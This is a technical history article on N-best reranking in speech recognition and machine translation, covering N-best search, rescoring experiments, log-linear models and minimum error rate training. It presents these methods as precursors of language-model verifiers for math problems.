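# N-best reranking in speech recognition and machine translation as a precursor of language-model verifiers

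## What are N-best reranking and language-model verifiers?

N-best reranking is a method for improving the output of a system that transcribes speech, translates or otherwise produces text. The system proposes several complete candidates for one input, a second model scores each of them, and the highest-scoring candidate becomes the output. Speech researchers began using this method in 1989, and translation researchers had adopted it by 2004. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI applied much the same method to school mathematics problems. One language model wrote a hundred solutions to each problem, and another, which the researchers called a verifier, estimated how likely each solution was to be correct.

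Verifiers use a selection scheme that is decades older than they are, though people sometimes count them among the contributions of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for producing text with language models, attributes the wider family of such methods to several communities, including alignment researchers. It describes reranking as a classical approach that began in speech recognition and parsing (the grammatical analysis of sentences), and lists OpenAI's verifier as a recent application. Judging how much credit alignment research deserves for verifiers therefore requires knowing which parts the older systems already had.

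### How a system assigns probabilities to sentences

A statistical speech recogniser starts from a recording O, which it represents as a long series of acoustic measurements, around a hundred per second. It looks for the word string W that is most probable given that recording. Estimating P(W | O) directly is awkward, so the classical recognisers turned it round with Bayes' rule:

P(W | O) = P(O | W) × P(W) / P(O)

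The recording is the same for every candidate sentence, so P(O) cannot change the ranking and drops out. That leaves P(O | W) and P(W). The acoustic model supplies P(O | W), the probability of these sounds if someone had said W. The language model supplies P(W), the probability of W as a piece of English, without considering the recording. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2007) explains this as a noisy channel, where a clean sentence is distorted into a signal and the recogniser has to recover the sentence from it.

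The language models in those systems were simple. A bigram model estimates the probability of each word from the previous word, and a trigram model from the previous two.

Machine translation adopted the same algebra. *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown et al., 1993) defines the best translation of a French string f as the most probable English string e given f, which is the e that maximizes Pr(e) × Pr(f | e). The first term favours good English and the second favours English that accounts for the French.

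Neural translation systems and present-day language models mostly skip the inversion. They compute the probability of an output y for an input x directly, one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Either way, the system can score any complete output it is given. Returning the output with the highest score is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding.

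### Why no system can examine every output

Scoring one sentence takes little computation, but there are far too many possible sentences to score them all. A vocabulary of 20,000 words, the low end for a large-vocabulary recogniser, allows about 10⁴³ strings of ten words.

Early recognisers got round this with the Viterbi algorithm, which discards a partial path as soon as a better one reaches the same point in the search. This is safe only if the rest of the sentence does not depend on how the path got there. A bigram model meets this condition because the next word's probability depends only on the last word. With a trigram model the algorithm can fail because, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, the discarded path may have been the one whose last two words made the next word likely. A neural model conditions on everything written so far, so it cannot use this shortcut at all.

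Beam search is the usual compromise. At each step, the system extends every partial output it has kept, scores the extensions, and keeps only the best k. Suppose a model gives "that's" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "it's" 0.4, but the best continuation has probability 0.4 after "that's" and 0.7 after "it's". A system that always picks the most likely next word produces a two-word string with probability 0.20 and misses the one with 0.28. A beam of two keeps both first words and finds the better string. Translation systems generally use beams of between five and ten. Pruning can still discard the best sentence, but the search ends with several finished outputs instead of one, which provides a set of candidates for little extra computation.

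Sampling is another way to produce N candidates. The model picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability, and N separate runs give N candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero the model always takes the likeliest token, so every run would give the same text. In the OpenAI paper *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used temperature zero when the model had one attempt at a problem and 0.7 when it had a hundred.

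### Lists, lattices and the reranker

An N-best list, strictly speaking, holds the N candidates that the first system rates most probable for one input. (Writers on language models, Welleck and colleagues included, often use the term for a set of samples as well.) Jurafsky and Martin print a ten-best list from a recogniser for broadcast news, with two scores beside each sentence. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so numbers closer to zero are better. Three of the ten are enough to show how the scores work together:

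| Candidate | Acoustic score | Language score | Acoustic + 15 × language |
|---|---|---|---|
| it's an area that's naturally sort of mysterious | −7193.53 | −20.25 | −7497.28 |
| it's an area that's not really sort of mysterious | −7221.68 | −18.91 | −7505.33 |
| that scenario that's naturally sort of mysterious | −7189.19 | −22.08 | −7520.39 |

The weight of 15 came with this recogniser, and it keeps the much larger acoustic scores from overwhelming the language-model scores. "That scenario" fits the sounds best, while "Not really" is the most likely English. The correct transcript, in the top row, has the best total although it is not the best in either column.

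Here the first system had already ranked the right sentence first. Often it does not, so a second model, the reranker, rescores the complete candidates and can change which one the system returns. In the textbook's standard example, a recogniser uses a bigram model to list its 1,000 most likely sentences. A trigram model then gives each sentence a new language score, while the acoustic score stays the same. Using the trigram model during the search would have taken a lot of computation, but rescoring 1,000 finished sentences takes little.

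Lists are wasteful, though, because sentences like the ten in that example repeat most of the same words. A lattice, a compact graph of words, stores each alternative once and lets the sentences share it. If a sentence has ten positions with two possible words at each, a graph of twenty words represents 1,024 sentences. In real speech lattices, each word also has a start time, end time, acoustic score and language score, and a second model can rescore any path through the graph.

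In 2011, the computational linguist Kenneth Church and his co-authors described two-pass strategies of this kind as popular in speech recognition, translation and optical character recognition.

### The oracle and coverage

A reranker can only choose from the candidates it receives, so it cannot recover a correct sentence that is missing from the list. Researchers measure this limit with the oracle, the best candidate in the list as judged against the reference answer. A deployed system cannot make this selection because it has no reference answer. The oracle's score is the highest that any reranker can achieve on the same list.

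Coverage is the share of inputs for which at least one candidate is correct. Cobbe and colleagues call it test@N, the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in N guesses. If a model finds the right answer to 60 of 100 problems in its samples, a perfect verifier scores 60% and a real one scores 60% or less. For mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, coverage equals the oracle's accuracy. Transcripts and translations can be partly right, so the candidate an oracle chooses may still contain errors, and its quality needs a finer measure.

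### Word error rate and BLEU

In speech recognition that measure is the word error rate. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the current draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, define it by finding the smallest number of word insertions, substitutions and deletions that separate the recogniser's output from a correct transcript:

word error rate = 100 × (insertions + substitutions + deletions) / words in the correct transcript

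*The N-Best Algorithm* (Chow and Schwartz, 1989), which introduced N-best lists to speech recognition, gives a real example. The speaker said "Set chart switch resolution to high", but the recogniser's first choice was "Set charts which resolution to five".

3 substitutions / 6 words = 50%

The second candidate on the list got "high" right, lowering the error rate to 2 words in 6, or 33%. The correct sentence was fifth, so the oracle error rate for this list is 0%, and a good enough reranker could have removed every mistake without changing the recogniser. Word error rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.

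Translation has no single correct output to compare with, which makes scoring harder. BLEU, the measure that dominated the field for many years, counts how many of the word sequences in a translation also occur in one or more human reference translations:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that match a reference, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four-word sequences. A sequence counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in a reference. The brevity penalty lowers the score of outputs that are shorter than the reference, since otherwise a system could score well by producing only the few words most likely to match. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher being better, though papers usually multiply them by 100.

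Suppose the reference translation is "the ferry leaves at noon today" and the output is "the ferry departs at noon today". Five of the output's six words match, as do three of its five word pairs, one of its four three-word sequences, and none of its three four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies these proportions, so the one zero makes the whole score zero even though the translation is correct. This is why researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set before computing BLEU, and why a BLEU score for a single sentence is not very reliable.

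### The common formula

Word error rate and BLEU both need a reference answer. A system at work has none, so whatever chooses among its candidates has to manage with the input and the candidates alone. With that restriction, one scheme covers all the systems described so far. Draw candidates y₁, …, y_N for an input x, then return

ŷ = the yᵢ with the highest s(x, yᵢ)

where s is a scoring function. Welleck and colleagues give essentially this definition under the name best-of-N, and they allow the candidates to come from beam search, sampling or any other generator, meaning any system that produces complete outputs. In language-model work the name usually implies sampling. What differs from field to field is what goes into the slots.

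| | Speech recognition | Translation | Mathematics verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | a recording | a sentence in another language | a word problem |
| Generator | a recogniser with a simple language model | a translation system | a language model |
| Candidates | the N likeliest transcripts | the N likeliest translations, or N independent attempts | 100 sampled solutions |
| Score s(x, y) | first-pass score plus a weighted score from a stronger language model | a weighted sum of many scores, or one learned estimate of quality | estimated probability that the solution is correct |
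| Usual measure | word error rate | BLEU, later learned metrics | share of problems with the right final answer |

The method in the speech column is still in use. Jurafsky and Martin give a version for neural recognisers in which s is the recogniser's log probability divided by the length of the transcript, plus λ times the log probability from a separate language model. Engineers tune the weight λ on held-out data. Dividing by length offsets most models' bias towards short sentences.

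Translation researchers put more into the sum. Och, Gildea and colleagues (2004), in *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation*, combined a large number of features, many of them syntactic, in a log-linear model (a weighted sum of scores) and used it to pick a translation from an N-best list. A smaller version, which Welleck and colleagues describe, has three terms:

s(x, y) = log p(y | x) + λ₁ log p(x | y) + λ₂ log p(y)

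The three scores are the translation system's own score for its output, the score from a system that translates in the opposite direction, and a score for the output's fluency. Brown and colleagues had already derived the last two factors from Bayes' rule.

More recent translation work often replaces the sum with a single quality estimation model, which predicts how good a translation is without a reference translation. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses such a model to choose among independently generated candidates. The paper acknowledges that this is similar to traditional reranking. It claims novelty for treating N as a computing budget and measuring how quality changes as the budget and the models grow.

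For mathematics, Cobbe and colleagues scored candidates with a language model that reads the problem and a candidate solution and outputs the probability that the solution is correct. They trained it on solutions labeled right or wrong by their final answer alone. Later work, such as *Step-level Verifier-guided Hybrid Test-Time Scaling for Large Language Models* (2025), distinguishes verifiers that judge the final answer from verifiers that judge the reasoning steps. The selection rule has barely changed. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) still evaluates a verifier by scoring each candidate, returning the one with the highest score and checking whether it is right.

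The speech and translation formulas above include the generator's own probability as a term in the sum, so the reranker adjusts the generator's ranking without discarding it. The 2021 verifier's score has no such term, so any solution among the hundred samples competes on equal terms with the others, even if the generator gave it a low probability.

Self-consistency, the main rival to verifiers, samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. It compares the candidates' answers with each other instead of using a separate scorer to judge each candidate.

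## Why did speech recognisers start rescoring lists of candidates?

By the late 1980s, a system that answered spoken questions could use more than the sounds and the statistics of word order to work out what someone had said. It could also use syntax, meaning, the earlier conversation, and the rhythm and pitch of the voice. Researchers called each kind of evidence a knowledge source. The obvious design combined all the sources in one search, so that each helped decide which words could come next at every point in the sentence.

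Chow and Schwartz, of the research company BBN, saw two problems with that design. First, some grammatical evidence spans long distances. A verb may have to agree with a subject many words earlier, so the search has to keep many paths separate that it could otherwise merge. Second, every source has to work from left to right, predicting the next word from the previous ones, and some useful knowledge does not fit that form.

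The solution was to apply the knowledge sources in order. Those that rule out the most alternatives for the least computation run first and produce the N most likely whole sentences. The sources that need more computation then score only those N sentences. A bigram model runs in the first stage because the search network needs just one copy of each word, while higher-order models usually run in the second.

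### The N-best search

Recognisers of that period used hidden Markov models, which represent a word as a chain of states, each with its own probabilities for the sound in one short frame of audio. The search moves through the recording frame by frame, and the ordinary Viterbi algorithm keeps only the most probable path to each state. It can therefore discard the sentence "Set chart switch resolution to high". "Chart switch" and "charts which" sound almost the same and reach the start of "resolution" at about the same time, so the algorithm keeps only the higher-scoring one.

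The N-best algorithm treats each state, at each frame, in three steps:

1. Keep a separate record for every different sequence of words that leads to the state. "Set charts which" and "set chart switch" can now both continue into "resolution".
2. Where two paths contain the same words and differ only in timing, add their probabilities. Each record then stands for a word sequence, however the words line up with the audio.
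3. Discard any record whose probability is too far below that of the best one at the state, and keep at most N of the others.

After the last frame, the surviving records form the list. Chow and Schwartz printed eight candidates for this recording. Six combine two readings of the middle ("charts which" and "chart switch") with three endings ("five", "high" and "on"), and the other two add a stray "the". The three combinations with "charts which" come before any sentence with "chart switch", and within each group "five" comes before "high". Just two wrong preferences, one in the middle and one at the end, put the correct sentence fifth.

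Each state needs about N times as much memory as before. The algorithm saves time when merging several sets of N records by comparing each new record with a threshold instead of sorting them. Chow and Schwartz found that total computation grew more slowly than N.

### How often the list contained the right sentence

Rescoring would be useless if the correct sentence were often hundreds of places down the list. This was a real possibility, since the number of alternatives that could outscore the correct sentence grows exponentially with its length. Chow and Schwartz therefore measured where the correct sentence ranked in the lists for 215 test sentences.

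They did this once with a class grammar, which is a bigram model over groups of similar words, and once with no grammar. The class grammar had a perplexity of 100, which is roughly equivalent to choosing between 100 equally likely words at each point. With it, the correct sentence had an average rank of 1.8, and 99% of the correct sentences were in the top 24. With no grammar, the perplexity rose to 1,000, and about 20% of the correct sentences were missing from lists of up to 100.

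So even a weak language model made the first stage good enough for reranking. With the acoustic model alone, the correct sentence was missing from the list one time in five, and no reranker could have recovered it. Chow and Schwartz expected correct sentences to rank higher with newer acoustic models, which made half as many word errors as the one in this test.

They also suggested two other uses for the lists. One was discriminative training, which teaches a model to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers had been making up wrong answers from general statistics about typical errors, whereas an N-best list supplied the recogniser's own wrong candidates for each sentence. The other was testing whether a grammar was too permissive, by checking which of those wrong candidates it accepted. They were a better test than random sentences, most of which a recogniser would never produce.

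The exact algorithm was too slow for a live system. Schwartz and Austin, in *Efficient, High-Performance Algorithms for N-Best Search* (1990), reduced the computation by about a factor of ten. Their version keeps two paths apart only if the previous word differs, on the assumption that earlier words hardly affect when the current word starts. On 300 sentences, the first choice was correct about 62% of the time, and the correct sentence was missing from the top 100 only 4% of the time. Another method, which kept one path inside each word, needed even less computation but missed the correct sentence 8% of the time.

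Schwartz and Austin also pointed out that longer sentences need longer lists. If a recogniser gets each word right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets 60% of ten-word sentences completely right but only 36% of twenty-word sentences.

### A check digit as a second stage

The second stage could be a formula instead of a statistical model. American Express wanted to automate telephone calls in which merchants read out their ten-digit number and a customer's fifteen-digit card number. The last digit of each number is a check digit, which a formula computes from the others. A recogniser cannot apply the formula during its search because the check needs every digit.

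*A Tree-Trellis Based Fast Search for Finding the N Best Sentence Hypotheses* (Soong and Huang, 1990) describes a search developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories for this problem. It produces complete candidates one at a time, starting with the most probable, and stops when one passes the check. With up to ten candidates, accuracy rose from 84% to 98% on 114 card numbers and from 82% to 97% on 100 merchant numbers. The recordings came over real telephone lines, some with music or other conversations in the background.

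Of all the early systems, this one is closest to a verifier, since it accepts or rejects a complete answer using a test of validity that the generator could not apply. The large gain depended on check digits, an unusually good test that ordinary sentences don't provide. In the list that Soong and Huang printed, the wrong candidates differed from the right number by only one or two digits, the kind of error that check digits are meant to catch.

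### Rescoring another laboratory's list

Because the first stage outputs plain text, one research group could rescore another's candidates. Ostendorf, Kannan and colleagues did this in *Integration of Diverse Recognition Methodologies Through Reevaluation of N-Best Sentence Hypotheses* (1991), using a Boston University model to rescore lists from BBN. The Boston model scored each speech sound as a whole, rather than frame by frame as a hidden Markov model does. Scoring whole sounds allowed a more detailed description of each one but made a full search impractical. Scoring only BBN's top 20 candidates was manageable, and they included the correct sentence 98% of the time.

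On the February 1989 test set, the best version of the Boston model gave these results:

| Scores used to rank the 20 candidates | Sentences correct | Average rank of the correct sentence |
|---|---|---|
| BBN, original order | 71.3% | 1.73 |
| BBN, rescored with tuned weights | 75.7% | 1.75 |
| Boston, without BBN's acoustic score | 68.0% | 1.86 |
| BBN and Boston together | 79.3% | 1.56 |

The Boston model alone was worse than BBN's, but adding it raised accuracy from 75.7% to 79.3%, presumably because the two models made different mistakes. However, more than half of the total gain over the original order came from rescoring the list with BBN's model and better weights.

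The benchmark test of February 1991 was less encouraging. BBN's rescored lists gave 73.0% of sentences correct. Adding the Boston scores left that figure unchanged and raised the word error rate from 5.3% to 5.6%. This run was not a repeat of the first experiment, because it used a different grammar and a simpler Boston model that ignored neighbouring sounds. But it was the fairer test of the weights, which Ostendorf and colleagues had tuned on the 1989 set.

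The total score was a weighted sum of five numbers: the two acoustic scores, the grammar score, the number of words and the number of speech sounds. To choose the weights, Ostendorf and colleagues minimised a generalised mean of the correct sentence's rank rᵢ over S training sentences:

m = ((r₁ᵖ + r₂ᵖ + … + r_Sᵖ) / S)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average rank. As p falls towards minus infinity, only first places count, so the measure becomes the percentage of sentences correct. Speech recognition's real goal was to maximise that percentage, but the optimiser kept getting stuck in poor solutions, so they used p = −1, the harmonic mean. With this setting, the optimiser concentrates mainly on correct sentences that are already near the top of the list, because moving one from second place to first counts ten times as much as moving one from twentieth to tenth (1 − 1/2 = 0.5, against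 1/10 − 1/20 = 0.05).

### Early neural rescoring

BBN was also trying neural networks on its lists. Austin, Makhoul and colleagues, in *Continuous Speech Recognition Using Segmental Neural Nets* (1991), trained a small network to estimate which of 53 speech sounds a stretch of audio contained. A network like this needs the start and end of each sound, and no efficient search could find them. With a list, the hidden Markov model could supply these boundaries for each candidate. The network's scores alone gave a word error rate of 20.3%. Combining them with the recogniser's scores reduced the recogniser's error rate from 9.1% to 8.5%.

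Austin and colleagues argued that the combination could never be less accurate than the original recogniser, since tuning could give a useless score no weight. That is only true on the tuning data. The weights may be wrong for new data, as the rise in word errors on the Boston benchmark shows.

A year later the BBN group put into practice the suggestion about wrong examples. Austin, Zavaliagkos and colleagues, in *Improving State-of-the-Art Continuous Speech Recognition Systems Using the N-Best Paradigm* (1992), produced lists for all their training sentences and compared each wrong candidate with the correct transcript. If the speaker had said "carriers were in Atlantic" and a candidate read "carriers one Atlantic", the network learned to reject the sounds of "one" at that place. This reduced its own word error rate on one test set from 11.6% to 9.0%. (Later work on training losses for rerankers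 developed the idea much further.)

The recogniser's error rate on that set was 3.5%, so reranking by the network alone would have more than doubled the errors. Combined with the recogniser's scores, the network reduced the rate to 3.3% with two candidates, 2.9% with four and 2.8% with twenty. On a separate test set, the rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%.

These gains varied across new recordings. In *A Hybrid Neural Net System for State-of-the-Art Continuous Speech Recognition*, Zavaliagkos, Zhao and colleagues reported that a larger hybrid made about 25% fewer word errors on three test sets. On the September 1992 test sets, which were harder for every system, the word error rate fell only from 6.0% to 5.5%, and they could not explain the difference.

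### Learning from the recogniser's mistakes

In *Combining Knowledge Sources to Reorder N-Best Speech Hypothesis Lists* (1994), Rayner, Carter and colleagues at the research institute SRI International learned linguistic features from correct and incorrect candidates. Their recogniser, which handled questions about air travel, often misheard "a list of" as "a list the". When a correct and an incorrect candidate for the same recording differed in this way, the correct one nearly always contained "a list of", so that phrase received a positive score and "a list the" a negative one.

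To compute such a score, the method counts how often a feature appears only in the correct candidate of a pair (g) and how often only in the incorrect one (b). If g is larger, the score is

d = −log₂(2(b + 1) / (g + b + 2))

and if b is larger, g and b change places and the sign flips. A phrase with nine good occurrences and one bad one scores about 1.6. With the counts reversed it scores −1.6. The features included word sequences, grammar rules and relations such as which noun is the subject of which verb.

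On 1,001 recordings, with ten candidates each, the full method reduced word error rate from 7.4% to 6.4%. Choosing the first candidate that the grammar could analyse, a popular method at the time, gave 6.9%. Always choosing the candidate with the fewest errors would have given 3.0% (the oracle rate), so Rayner and colleagues closed a little under a quarter of the gap. Rescoring with a trigram model over word classes reduced word errors further, but that model had far more training data.

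Over 80% of the learned scores were negative. Rayner and colleagues suggested that the method worked because it modelled one recogniser's characteristic mistakes, which a language model trained only on correct English might not detect. The drawback is that these mistakes can change with the next version of the recogniser. An earlier experiment had also overestimated the gains because the same speakers appeared in the training and test data. When Rayner and colleagues separated the speakers, the overall gains shrank and simple word sequences became much less useful.

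### Lists against lattices

BBN's rescoring models often halved the error rate of the first pass. But in a 1992 evaluation on newspaper text with a 20,000-word vocabulary, the right sentence was often missing from the list, even though the stronger models would have scored it above every sentence on it. In *Is N-Best Dead?* (1994), Nguyen, Schwartz and colleagues therefore replaced the early list with a lattice. With about ten branches after each word, a lattice for a twenty-word sentence represents about 10²⁰ candidates.

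Accuracy fell slightly. The lattice had added the correct sentences missing from the old lists, but it had also added many more wrong ones. Both kinds outscored everything on the old lists, and the search often chose a wrong one. After Nguyen and colleagues retuned the weights, the lattice gave 5% fewer word errors than the list, a much smaller gain than they had hoped.

Researchers kept using lists mainly because they were convenient. They could try any scoring function on a finished sentence without changing the search, and could tune weights in seconds or minutes, whereas repeated recognition runs took days. BBN still rescored lists with the neural and Boston models, each of which removed about 10% of word errors. A four-gram model over word classes removed 8% on the air-travel task. BBN also sent lists to groups that had no advanced recogniser so they could test their own language software.

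### From n-grams to large language models

Higher-order n-grams could be added to a lattice, but they made the graph much larger. Rescoring a finished list became more attractive with neural language models, which condition on all the preceding words. Recurrent networks do this by carrying forward a summary of those words. Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, credits Mikolov and colleagues with showing in 2010 that these networks were much better rescorers than n-grams. By 2019, Shin and colleagues were rescoring lists with a pretrained transformer, the type of network behind present-day language models.

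Masked language models, such as RoBERTa, need a complete sentence because they learn to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides. To score a candidate, the rescorer hides each word in turn and adds up the log probabilities the model gives to the hidden words. Salazar and colleagues introduced this sum in 2020 as the pseudo-log-likelihood. A search that builds sentences from left to right cannot use it, because the search has not yet produced the words to the right.

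Meanwhile, recognisers have taken over part of the language model's job, because they now learn a good deal about likely word sequences from recordings paired with transcripts. Many research groups now report results without a separate language model. Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, tested whether one still helps. On the harder recordings in LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, adding one reduced word error rate from 5.00% to 3.88%. They applied the language model's score during the search rather than to a finished list, so the result shows the benefit of a second score but not of rescoring a list.

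Among the stronger language models, halving the perplexity lowered word error rate by about 16% on LibriSpeech but by only about 3% on a large Spanish task. Zeineldeen and colleagues think the amount of additional text is a likely reason. LibriSpeech comes with about 80 times as much separate text as transcribed speech, and the Spanish task with only about six times as much, so the Spanish language model could add less to what the recogniser had already learned.

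Making the language model larger did little by itself. On one LibriSpeech set, the error rate was 5.02% with no language model and 3.75% with a 422-million-parameter model trained on matching text. A general-purpose model with 1.5 billion parameters gave 4.29%, which fell to 3.65% after researchers adapted it to the task and to the recogniser's vocabulary.

Another option is to build the language model into the recogniser by training it to take audio as input. *LLMs and Speech* (Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues, 2026) compared this with keeping the two models separate and adding their scores. With a 7-billion-parameter language model and test recordings similar to the training data, the separate models had a word error rate of 5.73%, against 6.05% for the built-in version. With a smaller language model on a more varied public benchmark, the built-in version had the lower error rate, 10.29% against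 11.06%.

### What a list still adds in 2026

Modern lists still contain much better transcripts than the ones recognisers choose. Novosad used a small recogniser with a word error rate of 6.02% on one LibriSpeech set. Always choosing the best candidate would have reduced this to 4.44% with 16 candidates and 3.53% with 128. He tried eleven ways to choose better candidates using only the recogniser's own probabilities and acoustic features, but none gave a statistically significant improvement with 16 candidates. As lists grew from 4 to 128 candidates, the correlation between the recogniser's scores and actual errors fell by about half, while the correlation for RoBERTa's scores fell by about a fifth.

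He used RoBERTa's scores to choose the candidate with the lowest expected character error, which reduced word error rate on a separate test set from 5.96% to 5.42%. The same method helped in 11 of 13 test conditions. It failed in very heavy noise, where the candidates were poor, and on a set where the first choice was already the best available 91.5% of the time. Together with the Spanish result, this suggests that a second model helps when it has information the first one lacks and the list contains a better candidate than the first choice.

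Those conditions are easier to meet when recognition is hard. *Cached LLM Probability Retrieval for Speech Recognition* (2026) compares large and small language models trained to choose from a recogniser's list. Replacing a 0.5-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one lowered word error rate by 0.49 points on LibriSpeech, but by 1.79 points in heavy noise and 1.59 on recordings of meetings.

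Speech decoded from the brain is another hard case. *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring* (2026) uses signals from 256 electrodes over the area that controls speech, and a trigram model produces 100 candidates per sentence. The list included the true sentence 89% of the time, and the oracle error rate, which assumes the best candidate is always chosen, was 2.5%. Without rescoring, the error rate on the test sentences was 8.09%.

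Newer recognisers often produce no list to rescore. *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes N-best rescoring as standard and less computationally demanding than running a language model throughout the search. But it notes that systems built on large language models tend to use greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step and so produces only one candidate.

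A large language model can also write a corrected transcript instead of choosing one. If it sees the whole list, the places where candidates disagree show which words the recogniser was unsure about. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) measures the result by the share of the gap that it closes:

ρ = (first-choice error − corrected error) / (first-choice error − oracle error)

By this measure, Rayner and colleagues scored 0.23 in 1994. A reranker can score at most 1, but a system that rewrites the candidates can score higher because it can use words that appear in none of them. When the recogniser is already accurate, the main decision is whether to change its first choice.

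*Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) notes reported gains from systems trained on N-best lists, but finds that a language model without such training mostly makes a transcript worse when it sees only that one. In the paper's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, corrected its own transcripts without hearing the audio again. It introduced errors into 13% to 32% of the previously perfect transcripts, depending on the data set, compared with 1% to 3% when it had the audio.

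The instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the audio may not explain the whole difference. A second model, which rarely edited anything, did not show the same pattern. In one medical recording, Gemini without the audio changed the correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". A reranker could have made that mistake only if the recogniser had put "loss of hearing" on the list.

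## How were rerankers trained to tell good candidates from bad ones?

The Boston University reranker of 1991 had five weights. By 2005, a reranker for parsing (grammatical analysis) used more than 500,000 features, each with its own weight, which is too many to tune by trial and error. Researchers needed a loss (a formula that measures how badly a set of weights ranks the candidates) and a procedure for reducing it. Translation researchers settled on a general form for the score, and parsing researchers worked out many of the training methods.

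### The log-linear model

Classical translation systems ranked each English translation e of a foreign sentence f by the product P(e) × P(f | e). In *Discriminative Training and Maximum Entropy Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, Och and Ney (2002) raised three objections to this method. The product is the best choice only if both probabilities are exactly right, and the models in use estimated them poorly. There was no obvious way to add other evidence, such as a dictionary. Systems also often did about as well with P(e | f) in place of P(f | e), which Bayes' rule gives no reason to expect.

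Their alternative models the probability of a translation directly:

P(e | f) = exp(λ₁h₁(e, f) + λ₂h₂(e, f) + … + λ_M h_M(e, f)) / Z(f)

Each h is a feature, which can be any number a program can compute from the two sentences, and each λ is its weight. Z(f) is the sum of the numerator over all possible translations of f, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every candidate translation of f, so a system can ignore it when choosing among them. The model is called log-linear because the logarithm of the probability is a weighted sum of the features, apart from a constant.

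The old product is the special case in which log P(e) and log P(f | e) are the only features and both weights equal 1. Speech engineers already gave their models unequal weights. Och and Ney pointed out that such weights make no sense under Bayes' rule but are normal in a log-linear model.

Och and Ney fitted the weights by maximising the probability of human translations of a small development set. This objective has a single peak, so hill climbing will reach the best weights. However, the normalising term Z(f) sums over too many sentences to compute, so they replaced it with a sum over an N-best list. The human translation was sometimes missing from that list, so they used the candidate with the fewest word errors, compared with any of the human translations, as the correct answer.

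They tested the method on Verbmobil, a German–English translation task that used spoken dialogues about appointments, travel and hotels. The development set had 276 sentences and the test set 251. Human judges also rated how wrong each translated sentence was.

| System | BLEU | Error according to judges |
|---|---|---|
| Four basic features, equal weights | 43.9 | 35.9% |
| The same features, trained weights | 49.7 | 32.5% |
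| + number of words in the output | 54.1 | 29.9% |
| + a second language model | 55.0 | 29.1% |
| + a conventional dictionary | 55.2 | 28.8% |

Better weights and a simple word count account for 10.2 of the 11.3 BLEU points. Only the dictionary feature, which added 0.2 points, required reranking, because the search could not compute it as it went along. In this experiment, the N-best list was much more useful as training data than as a set of candidates to choose from.

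### Minimum error rate training

Raising the probability of good translations does not necessarily reduce errors, because a system can simply become more confident about sentences it already gets right. In speech recognition, *Minimum Classification Error Rate Methods for Speech Recognition* (Juang, Chou and Lee, 1997) had already contrasted estimating probabilities with minimising errors directly. Och and Ney suggested at the end of their paper that translation systems might also be trained to minimise errors directly, and *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) provided a method, usually known as MERT.

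The number of errors is hard to minimise with gradient-based methods. A small change in a weight usually leaves the same candidate in first place, so the number of errors stays the same and the gradient is zero. The number jumps only when another candidate moves into first place.

Och's solution relies on the score being a weighted sum. If every weight but one stays fixed, and γ is the value of the remaining one, a candidate's score is a + bγ. Here b is the candidate's value for that feature and a is the rest of its score. On a graph, this is a straight line. Suppose that a development set has only two sentences, with these candidates:

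| Sentence | Candidate | Score | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | B | 2 + γ | 0 |
| 1 | C | −1 + 2γ | 3 |
| 2 | D | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | E | 2 + γ | 1 |

For sentence 1, A has the highest score until γ reaches 1, where B's line crosses it. B then leads until γ reaches 3, where C overtakes it. (A and C cross at 2, but B is above them both there, so the winner stays the same.) For sentence 2, E overtakes D when γ is 2. Putting the crossing points in order gives the total error for every possible value of γ:

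| Value of γ | Winners | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | A and D | 5 |
| 1 to 2 | B and D | 3 |
| 2 to 3 | B and E | 1 |
| above 3 | C and E | 4 |

Any setting between 2 and 3 is best. Och's method computes exactly where each jump occurs, so along a single line it cannot get stuck in a local optimum the way the Boston group's optimiser did in 1991.

Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008), in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*, describe the full procedure:

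1. Translate the development sentences with the current weights and keep an N-best list for each.
2. Choose one weight to vary, or a direction in which several weights change together.
3. For each sentence, find the candidates that come first as γ runs from minus infinity to infinity, and the points where one replaces another.
4. Merge the crossing points from all the sentences, keep a running total of the errors, and move γ into the interval with the lowest total.
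5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 in other directions.
6. Translate the sentences again with the new weights, add any new candidates to the lists, and start again. Stop when the lists and the weights no longer change.

BLEU is computed from counts of matches and words that can be summed over sentences, so the same search works with those counts even though BLEU itself is not a sum of sentence errors. Step 6 has to repeat the translation because an N-best list covers only a tiny part of what the system could produce. Weights that look ideal on the old lists may favour terrible translations that the old weights had kept off those lists.

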